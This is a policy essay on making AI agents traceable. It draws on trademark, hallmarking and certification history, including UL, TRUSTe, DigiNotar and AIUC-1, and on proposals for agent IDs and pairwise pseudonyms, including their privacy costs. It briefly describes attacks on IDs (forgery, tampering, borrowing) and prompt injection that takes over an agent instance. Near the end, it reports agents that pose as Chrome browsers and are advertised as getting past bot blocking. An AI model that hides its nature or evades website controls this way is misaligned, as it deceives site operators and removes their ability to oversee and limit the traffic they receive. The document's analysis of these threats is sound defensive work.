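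A counterfeit mark sends the buyer to the wrong company, just as a false user agent text would send the owner of the lens shop to the firm whose name the visitor had used. The company named on the fake has a strong reason to show that it didn't make the product and to help find whoever did. But it still needs someone to sue, and a seller who ships small parcels from abroad under a changing name can be as hard to find as an anonymous operator.

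### What carries over to AI agents

A company that sells an agent under its own brand has some of the same reasons to look after it. If many website operators associate PriceHelper with overloads, they will block it, its price alerts will stop working and its customers will leave, so the company would want to correct the fault before that happened. It would also want to stop others from using the name, and it could sue a rival that sold price alerts as PriceHelper. It would have a harder case against somebody who only put "PriceHelper" in the user agent field, because the people who read that field are website operators, not customers choosing a price-alert service.

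Such imitation is also far easier than counterfeiting a handbag, because copying an agent's name takes a few keystrokes, while a fake handbag has to be sewn and shipped past customs officers who can seize it. The guilds Richardson describes dealt with weak legal protection by choosing features that were easy for them to produce and hard for a forger to copy, and a digital signature has the same property.

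An AI agent's mark doesn't have to be memorable, because a website's server can check a long string of digits as easily as a person recognises a logo. In *AI and the "Death of Trademark"*, Grynberg (2019) argues that trademarks are valuable because people have limited attention and need a shortcut through all the information about a product. He imagines an AI shopper that could read everything and would depend on brands much less.

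But a signature, like a trademark, works only if someone chooses to use it. Sellers usually use trademarks because buyers pay more for a brand they trust than for an unbranded product. An agent's operator may gain nothing by signing, because many websites treat anonymous visitors the same as known ones, and a site that can recognise an agent can also block it or charge its operator. Until websites treat unsigned agents worse than signed ones, the operators most likely to cause trouble have the least reason to sign.

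The people an agent harms are often not its customers, either. A buyer let down by a brand can go elsewhere next time, but the owner of the lens shop never bought anything from the price-alert firm and has no purchases to withhold. The firm's customers may even be pleased with an agent that reads prices 200 times a second, since their alerts arrive sooner. A brand's reputation among its buyers can therefore improve while it harms other people, whose only commercial recourse is to block its agent.

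The best-known name connected with an agent may also belong to the wrong party. In the nineteenth century, a British naval officer's sword often had a blade from Solingen in Germany, a hilt by one craftsman and a wire-bound grip by another. According to Tuite's *British Naval Edged Weapons*, the name on the blade was usually that of the cutler who assembled and sold the sword. No rules governed whose name went there, so a hatter or a jeweller could add his own. An agent built on a well-known model is also assembled from parts made by different parties. The model's brand corresponds to the Solingen blade, and a shop dealing with the agent cannot tell from it which of thousands of firms wrote the instructions. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun switched between several companies' models, so the model brand could change while the person responsible stayed the same.

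The crab and lobster symbols that marked MJ Rathbun as an OpenClaw agent had a different weakness. Anyone who installs OpenClaw can display them and give the agent any instructions. This resembles the *Barcamerica* case, where the owner of the name didn't check what others did under it. A company that wanted to use its brand to vouch for other people's agents would have to supervise those people or be able to cut them off.

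For tracing an agent, the London baker's seal is a better model than the modern brand. The baker had to use the seal whether or not it brought him customers, and officials could trace it to him and punish him. This worked because the baker, his oven and the officials were all in one city. MJ Rathbun's operator could have lived in any country and might have had no customers to lose.

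## Certification marks: how a third party came to vouch for goods

London's officials could identify a baker by the seal on a loaf, but they had to weigh the loaf to find out whether it was underweight. Silver was harder to check because nobody can see how much copper a spoon contains. English law therefore required an independent tester to stamp silver before its maker could sell it. In modern law, a "certification mark" is a sign that its owner lets others use on goods or services that meet the owner's standard.

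### The goldsmiths' two stamps

A statute of 1300 forbade goldsmiths to release any silver vessel until it bore a leopard's head. The "guardians of the craft" went from shop to shop testing, or assaying, the metal, and stamped silver that was at least 92.5% pure. According to London Assay Office's *History of Hallmarking*, Edward III required a second mark in 1363 to identify the goldsmith. An official who found a substandard cup could then trace both its maker and the body that had approved it.

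In 1478 a new statute made the Goldsmiths' Company, the London guild, liable for fines if its Touch Warden, the officer in charge of testing, stamped metal below the standard. The Company took steps to make its testers traceable only after it became liable for their mistakes. It hired a professional assayer to work at Goldsmiths' Hall, which is probably where the word "hallmark" comes from, and added a letter to the stamp that changed every year to identify the warden responsible.

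The system suffered from both cheating and error. When Parliament taxed silver plate in 1720, many goldsmiths tried hard to avoid having their work properly marked. From 1757 forgers of hallmarks faced the death penalty. In 1773 the Company opposed new assay offices in Birmingham and Sheffield, but a parliamentary inquiry supported the new offices and found errors in the work of the Company's own office.

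A British hallmark today has three compulsory parts, which identify the sponsor, the purity of the metal and the assay office. The sponsor is the business that submits the article, even if another business made it. No two sponsors at one office have the same mark, according to the London Assay Office's *Hallmarking Guidance Notes* (2022). According to the Goldsmiths' Company's *History of the Company*, the date letter has been voluntary since 1999, so a buyer can trace a new ring to a business and an assay office but not always to a year.

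### How a toaster gets the UL mark

UL, founded in 1894 as Underwriters' Laboratories, is the leading American certifier of product safety. It published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903 and has since developed more than 1,300.

When a manufacturer wants the UL mark for a toaster, UL tests the toaster against the relevant standard. If it passes, it becomes a "Covered Product" under UL Solutions' *Follow-Up Service Terms* (2024), and the manufacturer may use the mark under a contract. The manufacturer must also tell UL where it will make the toaster, because UL sends inspectors to those factories under its *Follow-Up Services program*.

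UL Solutions' inspectors normally visit factories without warning (UL Solutions, 2023). They choose samples at random from products that carry the mark or are about to, and compare each one with a written procedure for that product. They also check the factory's records and the calibration of its test instruments (UL Solutions, 2023).

If the toaster now contains a different switch, the inspector issues a variation notice. The manufacturer can then rebuild the toasters to match the procedure, remove the mark from them, or ask for temporary acceptance of the new design. Under UL's (2014) rules, the manufacturer can keep the new switch permanently only if UL agrees to change the procedure. If a manufacturer no longer meets the standard, UL can withdraw its permission to use the mark.

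In 2009 UL tested almost 90,000 products and authorised its mark on 20 billion items, so it can have examined only a tiny fraction of them. Buyers can still rely on the mark because factories make close copies of the products UL tested, and because an inspector may visit a factory on any working day.

### Four ways to lose a certification mark

The U.S. Code defines a certification mark as a word, name, symbol or device that someone other than its owner uses, or that the owner genuinely intends to let others use. The mark must certify the origin, material, mode of manufacture, quality, accuracy or another characteristic of goods or services, or that members of a union or other organisation did the work. The US Patent and Trademark Office's guide *Certification mark applications* gives the example of a dishwasher with two marks. The LG logo identifies the brand, and the Energy Star logo means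 that it has met the US Environmental Protection Agency's energy efficiency standard.

A certifier that registers its mark must file a copy of its standards. It must also declare that it controls the mark's use and does not make or sell the certified goods. Section 14(5) of the Lanham Act (*Cancellation of registration* in the U.S. Code) lists four grounds for cancelling the registration. Anyone who expects the registration to damage them can apply to cancel it at any time, and so can the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

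| Ground for cancellation | Abuse that the rule prevents |
|---|---|
| The owner does not control the use of the mark, or cannot legitimately do so | The mark appears on goods that nobody has checked |
| The owner produces or markets the goods or services that it certifies | The certifier favours its own products and fails those of its competitors |
| The owner permits uses of the mark for purposes other than certifying | The mark becomes a brand or a decoration, and buyers cannot tell what it means |
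| The owner refuses to certify, or to go on certifying, someone who meets the standard | The certifier shuts out a business for reasons unrelated to the standard |

Challengers have rarely won on these grounds. *Running Like Clockwork* (Heavner, 2013), a trademark lawyer's guide for certifiers, describes the fullest test of them, a 2012 case before the trademark office's appeal board. Swiss Watch International, an American company, tried to cancel the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's marks SWISS and SWISS MADE. The company had evidence that others misused the marks, but the board required only "reasonable steps" to control them, and the Federation could document years of monitoring and complaints. The board also let the Federation's members use brands such as SWISS ARMY because those brands were not virtually identical to the certification marks.

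On discrimination, the company argued that the Federation's standard should not require final inspection in Switzerland. The board replied that it had no power to judge the standard itself, only whether the Federation applied it evenly.

### Fromer's case against the certifiers

The legal scholar Jeanne Fromer argues in *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)* (2017) that this freedom lets certifiers defeat the purpose of their marks. She says a certifier can register a vague standard and apply it as it likes, or adopt a precise standard and change it to exclude particular businesses.

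Her example of a vague standard is the OU mark of the Orthodox Union, the dominant certifier of kosher food in the United States. The registered standard specifies little more than that Orthodox Union rabbis supervised production. Jezebel, a kosher restaurant that opened in Manhattan in 2012, applied for the mark. The Orthodox Union had no objection to the food but refused because the name belonged to a wicked woman in the Bible. The owners changed the name to JSoho to get the mark, and the restaurant closed within a year, though a change of chef and mixed reviews may have contributed.

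Fromer's second example is the film ratings of the Motion Picture Association of America, whose members were the six major Hollywood studios. David Waguespack and Olav Sorenson compared the association's ratings with those of Kids-in-Mind, a website with no financial ties to film producers. Among films with a moderate amount of sex, violence and swearing, the major studios' films were 24.2% less likely than independent ones to receive the restrictive R rating. The gap shrank to 7.1% when the researchers accounted for the independents' preference for controversial subjects. The rule against certifying one's own goods does not seem to cover this arrangement, because the studios make the films and their association only rates them.

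The Swiss watch standard is much more precise, but when the authorities raised the required Swiss share of a watch movement's value from 50% to 60%, small watchmakers complained that the change favoured their larger competitors.

Fromer wants certifiers to publish detailed standards and the reasons for their decisions, consult before making changes, hear appeals and submit to random audits. Competition authorities would deal with remaining abuses. She does not want the government to write the standards. The US Department of Agriculture took more than a decade to produce rules for "organic" food, and critics soon called them outdated.

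Fromer's examples can be read more favorably to the certifiers. She accepts that kosher diners may want a restaurant's name, as well as its food, to respect their religion, in which case a flexible standard served them. UL also fits her description less well than the Orthodox Union does. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, decides which standards UL may use to test products for workplaces, and publishes a preliminary and a final notice when UL asks to add more.

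Other scholars disagree about the remedy. Mogyoros (2022), in *Re-Certifying Trademark Law*, argues that certification marks work through buyers' trust in the certifier, without necessarily informing them about a standard. She would abolish the category and let certifiers use ordinary trademarks. Rubin (2019) finds that many breaches of the certification rules have no adequate remedy, but also considers the Lanham Act too restrictive for US states that act as certifiers. Within trademark law, Fromer's main point is hard to dispute, because the Swiss watch ruling left the content of a standard entirely to the certifier.

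### The privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

The certifiers Fromer describes turned businesses away. A certifier can also accept almost everyone, which brings in more fees and makes a lawsuit from an applicant less likely.

TRUSTe sold websites a seal meant to reassure visitors about their privacy. A dubious site gains much more from such a seal than a well-known shop that customers already trust. If the certifier hardly checks applicants, dubious sites will apply more often and get certified. Economists call it adverse selection when an offer attracts the people its maker most wants to avoid.

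Suppose 250 of 10,000 websites (2.5%) are untrustworthy. If 10% of the good sites and 22% of the bad ones buy the seal, it will appear on 975 good sites and 55 bad ones. A visitor who chooses a site with the seal then has a 5.3% chance of landing on a bad one, about twice the chance of a visitor who ignores the seal. If the certifier rejected 50 of the 55 bad applicants, the risk would drop to 0.5%.

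In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. He used a list of about half a million popular websites and test results from SiteAdvisor, a company that downloaded sites' programs to check for unwanted software and gave the sites email addresses to check for spam. By this measure, 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which checked applicants more carefully, did slightly better than average. SiteAdvisor did not test compliance with TRUSTe's privacy rules, so a site could fail its tests without breaking those rules. But visitors who took the seal to mean a site was safe were worse off for relying on it.

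The FTC brought a case against TRUSTe in 2014. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year, but it skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013. It settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its checks again.

Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues' *AI Certification* (2021) uses the term "symbol-substance decoupling" for when a certificate no longer matches what it certifies. The paper recommends repeated assessments by independent assessors who gather their own evidence, and serious consequences for failing. Certification can work under such conditions. The paper cites studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified companies were more likely to have real environmental practices, and companies with those practices performed better.

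### DigiNotar and the certificates for Google

Certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' keys, are certifiers too, and a failure at one can affect sites that never dealt with it. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one that covered Google's websites.

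Anyone with that certificate who could redirect internet traffic could pose as Google, and browsers would accept the fake site. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that about 300,000 internet addresses had probably been sent the false certificate, more than 99% of them in Iran. The intruder could have read the email of people using those addresses.

DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the one for Google and told the public nothing. The false Google certificate became publicly known in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had its own list of the authorities that could vouch for Google. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it was bankrupt by 20 September.

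That punishment was far quicker than a petition under section 14(5), because a few companies control the software that checks certificates. It also hurt DigiNotar's honest customers, who had to replace their certificates in a hurry. Google had never chosen DigiNotar, but browsers accepted a certificate for any website from any trusted authority, so the security of Google's users depended on the most careless of those authorities.

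### Who pays for a careless approval

Courts have sometimes let injured people sue a certifier. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware allowed a claim that UL had been negligent in approving a fire extinguisher that exploded. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes carrying the *Good Housekeeping* seal to sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation. She would have to show that the publisher had endorsed the shoes without reasonable care and that she had relied on the seal. She could not hold the publisher strictly liable, as she might a manufacturer. Neither court decided whether the certifier had been careless.

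A much larger case concerned breast implants that the French company PIP had filled with industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, but had to act if it had evidence that they might not meet the rules. The court left compensation to national law, and in 2021 a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

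Legislation can settle in advance when a certifier is liable. Britain's *Hallmarking Act 1973* makes an assay office liable in damages if it wrongly obliterates an ancient mark, unless it had reasonable cause to think it was allowed to. The EU's 2014 regulation on electronic identification makes companies that issue digital certificates liable for harm they cause through negligence. Issuers with the EU's "qualified" status must prove that they were not negligent. People who are harmed can still recover little from an issuer that has gone bankrupt, as DigiNotar did.

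If someone had certified PriceHelper, the owner of the lens shop would have a weaker claim than any of these people. The owner never relied on a certificate when the agent arrived, and courts are generally less willing to award damages in negligence for lost sales, which the owner suffered, than for injuries.

### Should a model provider certify agents?

A model provider is in some ways well placed to certify the agents that run on its models, because it can already search their logs and suspend their accounts. An outside certifier would have to ask the provider to do both.

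But many providers also sell their own agents, and putting their certification mark on those would break the rule against certifying one's own goods. A provider that certified only other companies' agents might comply with the letter of the rule, but it would still earn money from every call those agents made, so it would lose revenue whenever it refused to certify a heavily used one. It would also have a reason to refuse agents built on a competitor's model, though the rule against discriminatory refusal forbids this if the agents meet the standard. It would be safer for the provider to supply evidence to a certifier that has no stake in how much the agent is used.

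A refusal to certify would matter more if large websites began to admit only certified agents. Fromer describes the same effect in film, where many cinemas won't show unrated films, so a voluntary rating can feel compulsory. A certifier could then decide which price-alert firms stayed in business.

### When the certified agent changes

UL's method relies on each new toaster matching the last one. But an agent's operator can rewrite its instructions in a minute, give it a payment tool or move it to a different model, and its name and certificate may stay the same. PriceHelper might pass a test while limited to reading one page a minute, then overload the lens shop a week later because someone removed the limit.

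The certifier could treat such a change as UL treats a new switch. The certifier would record a digest of the agent's instructions and list of tools, and the operator would need approval for any change that altered the digest. If a provider hosts the model, the operator doesn't have its parameters and can't supply a digest of them, so the provider would have to report each new version.

Applied strictly, this rule would void a certificate over a corrected spelling mistake. A workable version would let operators make small changes freely and require a new test only for changes that affect what the agent can do, such as a new model, a new tool or a higher limit on requests. The certifier would have to draw that line in advance, but even small changes to instructions can alter an agent's behaviour unexpectedly. Cihon and colleagues suggest relying more on criteria that outlast a particular technology,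 such as the training of developers, and updating the technical ones as AI changes. Such a certificate would stay valid when the model changed, but a website would learn less from it about what the agent will do.

### AIUC-1, a certificate already on sale

In 2025 the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. Its standard has more than 50 controls in areas such as security, reliability and accountability. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a page from the British standards body BSI, describes a combination of audit and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. Since June 2026, certificate holders listed in the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) registry have been able to add an "AI Agent Trustmark" to their entries.

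The best independent assessment is *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by Lenny Zeltser, a security executive. Zeltser explains that AIUC retests agents every quarter between annual audits. This is a better control than the yearly check that TRUSTe neglected. But an agent can change many times in three months, and the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and find out which model versions, tools and data flows the auditors examined.

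AIUC appears to satisfy the rule against certifying one's own goods, since it sells insurance and certification, not agents. But it has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The agent's vendor also chooses and pays the auditor, much as companies paid the agencies that gave them inflated credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents. That is a serious incentive, like the fines that made the Goldsmiths' Company hire an assayer, but it applies only to losses that AIUC has insured. For example, the price-alert firm's insurance might not cover the lens shop's lost Saturday.

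The rule that a mark should serve only to certify is also difficult to apply to AIUC-1. The audit firm Sensiba begins an AIUC-1 assessment by defining which product or agent it will cover, but the standard does not define an agent, so the vendor has wide discretion. The trustmark appears on the company's registry entry, so a reader could easily think it covers every agent the company runs, including ones no auditor has seen. Equal treatment is hard to verify too, because some controls on safety and social effects depend on judgment, and a vendor can meet them with documents alone.

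If PriceHelper had this certificate, the owner of the lens shop might find the price-alert firm in the registry, but the firm could claim that an impostor had sent the requests. To rule that out, the certificate would have to name the firm's public key, and the agent would have to sign its requests. For tracing, the certifier could check much less than AIUC-1 requires. It would need to confirm what the firm's legal name is, that someone answers its contact address at weekends, and that the firm can stop every copy of its agent. The firm could then change its model without a new certificate, as a silversmith can keep his sponsor's mark when he starts making a different kind of spoon.

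## IDs for each running agent

The price-alert firm may run thousands of copies of PriceHelper at once, and a certificate for the product would cover all of them. If only one copy overloads the lens shop, the owner and the firm need a way to refer to that copy. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the first full proposal for such an identifier and compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to that plane's maintenance and incident records.

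### Why the ID belongs to an instance

Chan and colleagues define an instance as one user together with one history of interaction. A ChatGPT chat session, for example, is an instance. Asking for a new answer to an earlier question and continuing from there starts another instance, because the two conversations can develop separately.

Each ID covers one running agent because an agent's behaviour depends on what has already happened in its session. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently if their users gave them different instructions, an attacker has taken over one through prompt injection, or one has malfunctioned. A description of the model can't cover these differences because it has to hold for everyone who uses it.

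Existing identifiers don't single out one running agent across different services. A user account groups together everything one person's agents do, and an API token usually identifies a user or a device to a single service. If a lens shop issued a token to an agent called PriceHelper and later revoked it, the agent could carry on at a camera dealer's website, and the two businesses could not tell that they had the same visitor.

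The proposed identifier has two parts separated by a colon. PriceHelper's might be "pricehelper-2.1:7c19e2". The first part is the same for every copy of that version and changes when the firm moves the agent to a different model. The second part identifies a single copy. A website could therefore block one faulty copy or every copy of a faulty version.

### What an ID contains and who can see it

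Besides the identifier, an ID contains attributes or links to them. An attribute is any information that might help someone decide how to deal with the agent, such as past incidents, test results, its current instructions, or its connections with other agents. Some attributes describe one instance, and others describe a larger group. The lens shop might learn that this copy of PriceHelper has caused no trouble but other copies of the same version have overloaded a dozen websites.

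Because the identifier and the attributes are separate, different people can see different parts of the ID. Chan and colleagues suggest letting only public authorities see who the user is, and only in some cases. The agent's instructions are harder to handle because the shop has good reason to ask whether they contain a jailbreak (text that defeats a model's safeguards), but they may also contain the customer's private details. Software could check the instructions and disclose only the result. But nobody can take back a name after disclosing it, since whoever receives it can pass it on.

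Someone must also decide how long to keep the record, since the shop's owner may complain after the sub-agents have finished. Similarly, the law requires banks to keep certain records for fixed periods.

### Tracing a sub-agent to its ancestor

A sub-agent's ID can include the ID of the agent that created it. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent creates several sub-agents, possibly at different AI companies, and tells each to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the IDs back to the original agent and find its user in the AI companies' logs, with a warrant if necessary. The police could also ask internet providers to trace the network addresses, so Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs would save time.

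At the lens shop, each sub-agent requests only five pages a second, which might not look alarming. If the links show that all 40 IDs have the same ancestor, the shop's server can add the requests together and block the whole group.

But someone has to record these links, and a user can avoid them by copying the text of one session into a new one. The company that runs the model could look for similar text across the user's sessions, but this would be intrusive. The company also can't see everything that a customer builds. PriceHelper's model provider receives calls to its model, but the price-alert firm's own software sends the page requests from a rented computer. The provider could create an ID for each session, but the firm would have to attach it to the requests. Chan and colleagues say that such a business should pass on the provider's ID, which makes the system depend on the party it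 is meant to trace.

### Four conditions and three attacks

The owner can rely on an ID the shop receives only if four things are true. Chan and colleagues derive an attack from each of the first three.

| Condition | Attack if it fails | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| The ID is the same as the one its issuer created | Tampering, in which someone alters the ID on its way to the shop | An encrypted connection |
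| The issuer named in the ID really issued it | Forgery, in which someone invents an ID and puts another party's name on it | The issuer's digital signature, with a third party to vouch for the key |
| The ID belongs to the agent that presents it | Borrowing, in which one agent uses another's genuine ID | A cryptographic link between the ID and each thing the agent produces |
| The shop trusts the issuer | None listed | None, because the paper leaves this question open |

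Tampering is the easiest to prevent. Most websites already use TLS, the encryption behind addresses that begin with "https", which stops anyone on the network from changing an ID between the agent and the shop. The agent's operator can still edit the ID before sending it, for example to remove a past incident, but the issuer's signature exposes the change. The signature also prevents forgery, because a forger lacks the issuer's secret key.

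Borrowing is harder to prevent because a signed ID stays valid when somebody copies it. Every website that PriceHelper visits receives its ID, and a dishonest one could give a copy to its own agent. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard that binds signed information about a picture's origin to that picture. PriceHelper could similarly sign each page request together with its ID, using a key it never shares. A website that copied the ID would lack the key and could not sign new requests.

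An attacker who gets into the firm's computers can copy the key as well. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee that an identity belongs to only one instance unless the identity is bound to hardware. One way is to keep the key in a chip that signs with it but never releases it, so a copy of the agent on another machine cannot sign. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry of hardware-bound identities, but it is one person's draft and not an adopted standard.

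An ID can pass all these tests and still be wrong. DigiNotar's false certificates for Google carried valid signatures, and TRUSTe put its seal on websites that it had not rechecked. Ordinary carelessness can also make an ID misleading. When Chan and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model and its testing. An ID that linked to the card would have given readers outdated information.

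### Why anyone would show an ID

An operator that expects complaints has little reason to identify its agent, so Chan and colleagues consider who else could require an ID. Governments could require banks to ask for one before an agent makes a large payment. Websites could offer a fast and reliable interface only to agents that show an ID. A visitor that failed a CAPTCHA, a test to tell people from programs, might have to show an ID or accept slower service. The paper treats CAPTCHAs as a temporary measure because programs were already getting better at passing them.

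Website encryption spread in a similar way. Browsers began to warn visitors about sites without it, and it gradually became normal without a central authority forcing websites to adopt it. The comparison is imperfect because the few companies that make nearly all browsers could put pressure on every website at once, while a small lens shop has no such power over agents.

The shop could still set its own limit, such as one page a second for each network address that sends no ID. A person would hardly notice, but PriceHelper would drop from 200 pages a second to one if all its sub-agents shared an address. If each had its own address, together they could still request 40 pages a second, more than ten times the traffic of a busy day. The shop would then have to identify the sub-agents as a group or set a lower limit that might inconvenience people.

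### The case for small experiments

Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments. They think IDs are most justified for agents that can have a large effect, such as those that move money or contact people. Services could slow down agents without IDs but should still let them in, and companies that run AI systems could try out ways of issuing IDs.

People might trust IDs too much. If an attacker's agent commits a crime with a borrowed ID, suspicion falls on an innocent user, who may lack the expertise to show where the system failed. The paper therefore says that IDs should probably never be the only or conclusive evidence in an investigation. Companies might also use the information in IDs to rank users, and unfairly refuse some of them because of a statistical pattern. If agents with IDs came to deal mainly with each other, people who disliked the system would effectively have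 to join it.

The proposal also has little to offer people who run agents on their own machines, because they have no company to issue an ID. Strictly requiring IDs would lock them out or make them use a company's service. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated issuer like Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives website certificates to anyone who can show control of a domain name. That would keep the cost low, but control of a domain is weak evidence of who somebody is. MJ Rathbun's operator could probably have obtained such an ID in minutes, and Shambaugh would have learned only that the same agent was behind several posts.

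### A different identifier for every website

In August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators met at a workshop and designed a system that begins with the responsible person. The system, which Hadfield and colleagues describe, uses pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, an established method for website logins. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) explain that a login provider gives each website a different identifier for the same user, so the websites can't jointly track the user by that identifier. "Pairwise" means each identifier belongs to one pair, a user and a website.

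Applied to PriceHelper, the system might work like this:

1. The price-alert firm registers with an independent registry, which checks the firm's legal name and keeps it on file.
2. The registry creates an identifier for PriceHelper to use at the lens shop, say K7F2, and another for the camera dealer, say 9QXM. It can choose them at random or calculate them with a secret key. Real identifiers would be much longer, because NIST requires that nobody can guess them.
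3. PriceHelper visits the shop and presents K7F2. The shop's server confirms with the registry that the identifier exists but does not learn the firm's name.
4. PriceHelper presents K7F2 again on its next visit, and the server recognises it. If the shop and the dealer compare their logs, they find no identifier in common.
5. On the Saturday when the website stops responding, the owner blocks K7F2 and reports it to the registry, which can look up the firm.
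6. The registry discloses the firm's name if the law requires it to do so because of the harm PriceHelper caused.

A shop can choose to ignore an agent's identity, confirm only that it has an identifier, or ask for parts of an "agent profile" that the registry also holds. Hadfield and colleagues want every profile to include the models and tests behind the agent, the company that provides it, the person it acts for, and what it may do. They expect businesses to ask for more when more is at stake, much as people must show identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash in a shop. They also think the system could start with existing standards and would need no new law or public body.

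The owner can block K7F2 within minutes without knowing anybody's name. Finding the firm takes longer and depends on details that the proposal leaves open. The proposal describes the principal, whose name is on file, as the legal person for whom an agent ultimately acts, which here could be the lens customer. But the owner needs the provider's name from the profile, so the registry would have to treat that name as one it can disclose.

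The grounds for disclosure are vague too. Hadfield and colleagues mention harm and due process of law, but do not say how much harm is enough or who decides. A court case over one Saturday's sales could easily cost more than the sales were worth. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system with the same drawback. Victims cannot identify an agent's owner themselves and have to persuade the authorities to trace it. The paper, some of whose authors built the system, defends this as necessary for privacy, because companies that want to exploit an owner's identity could also use any method that let victims unmask the owner.

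For most complaints, the registry could forward the owner's message to the firm and shut off the firm's identifiers if nobody replied. This would stop the requests while keeping the firm's name private. In PriceHelper's case, the firm may not need even this much protection, since an organisation's identity is largely public already, as He and colleagues observe. The firm could put its name on every request without revealing anything about its customers. Pseudonyms matter much more when the agent belongs to a private person.

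### The privacy objection

In December 2026, Flanagan asked how much an observer could learn about her from the agents she uses. People may use agents to navigate websites despite a disability, manage an illness, look for affordable housing, or find new work without telling their current clients. Advertisers and data brokers already track people across websites, but their inferences are often uncertain. If all of a person's agents carried reliable IDs that led back to that person, these companies could combine the person's activities with far more confidence.

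An agent can also reveal more than a browser. A browser's history shows which pages a person opened, while an agent's messages may show what the person wanted, what limits they set and which decisions they were willing to delegate. The lens customer may have told PriceHelper to send an alert when the price falls below £400. A shop that could read this instruction would know it need not drop its price much below that. The agent profile that Hadfield and colleagues describe could include a field for the agent's intent, which might help a bank recognise a suspicious payment but would also give a seller this kind of information.

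Chan and colleagues described a related danger in 2024. An agent that works for someone over a long period builds up a record of that person's preferences, and its ID makes it easy to recognise. Businesses could try to influence the agent's recommendations, and political groups could use the agent to influence the person's vote.

Governments pose a different kind of danger because they can demand the records. Chan and colleagues warn that an overreaching government could force a company to reveal who is behind an agent. The danger grows if someone also has to certify that the agent is safe. In one of the paper's examples, a third party reads an agent's whole interaction history to check that nobody has hijacked it. For a personal agent, that history might include medical appointments, travel plans and dates. Companies and governments already hold much of this information, but in separate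 places. Public oversight might limit misuse in a country with independent courts, but most people live under governments with much weaker checks.

One way to reduce this risk would be to require full IDs only from the agents of businesses and governments. Personal agents would carry a user ID and perhaps the name of the model, and a court could order disclosure of the user's identity after a crime. That rule would work well for PriceHelper, which belongs to a company. MJ Rathbun apparently belonged to one private person, so the rule would have helped Shambaugh only if somebody had checked that person's identity before issuing the user ID. Even then, a court might have decided that an insulting blog post was not serious enough to justify disclosure.

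### How far pseudonyms answer it

Pairwise identifiers deal well with the most direct kind of tracking. Other designs let an agent withhold its attributes but still give it one permanent identifier. In *Who is the 'I' in AI? (2026)*, an agent chooses which attributes to show, but every profile it presents in a given field, such as finance, includes the same identifier. Two services in that field can match their records even if the agent has told them nothing else. The Chinese system has the same weakness, as He and colleagues acknowledge. An agent's public address is the same everywhere, so services can combine their records of it without learning its owner's name. If the agent books appointments for one household, those bookings may be enough to identify the owner.

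NIST warns that pairwise identifiers fail in much the same way when other personal details accompany them. Two shops that know a customer by different identifiers can still match their records by name, email address or delivery address. PriceHelper only reads prices, so a pseudonym could protect its customers well. An agent that buys the lens has to give the shop a delivery address, which removes most of that protection.

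Pseudonyms don't hide a person's intentions. If an agent sends a shop an instruction that includes the customer's price limit, the shop learns that limit whatever identifier the agent uses. The agent can prevent this only by sending less information.

The registry also holds sensitive information. If the shop's server contacts the registry on every visit, the registry can build up a list of the sites each agent uses. It could avoid this by giving agents signed credentials that websites can check without contacting the registry. But it would still know which person is behind each pseudonym, and a government could demand that information.

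The Chinese system divides the information between two government agencies, so that neither can identify an agent's owner alone. This protects against a dishonest employee or a data breach at one agency, but not against the state, which He and colleagues say can compel both. They accept that a cryptographic scheme requiring several bodies to cooperate would resist abuse better, but expect that the state would appoint those bodies too. They say nobody should use such a system where courts can't credibly restrain the authority that does the tracing, but decline to judge whether China's courts can.

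Pseudonyms have a drawback for the people agents harm, because businesses can no longer warn each other. After the lens shop blocks K7F2, PriceHelper can visit the camera dealer's site as 9QXM with a clean record. NIST lets related websites share an identifier, but only if they have a real operational reason and the user consents, and a troublesome operator would refuse consent. Only the registry can see that complaints about K7F2 and 9QXM concern the same firm. The registry would therefore have to count complaints and suspend the firm, and the firm would need a way to appeal.

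### What developers have built since 2024

Most agents that visit other people's websites had nothing like these IDs at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was an AI. Only seven had published stable user agent texts and network addresses that a website could use to recognise them. Six used texts resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, so their visits looked like a person's. Browser Use's developer advertised that the agent could browse "like a human" and get past systems that block bots.

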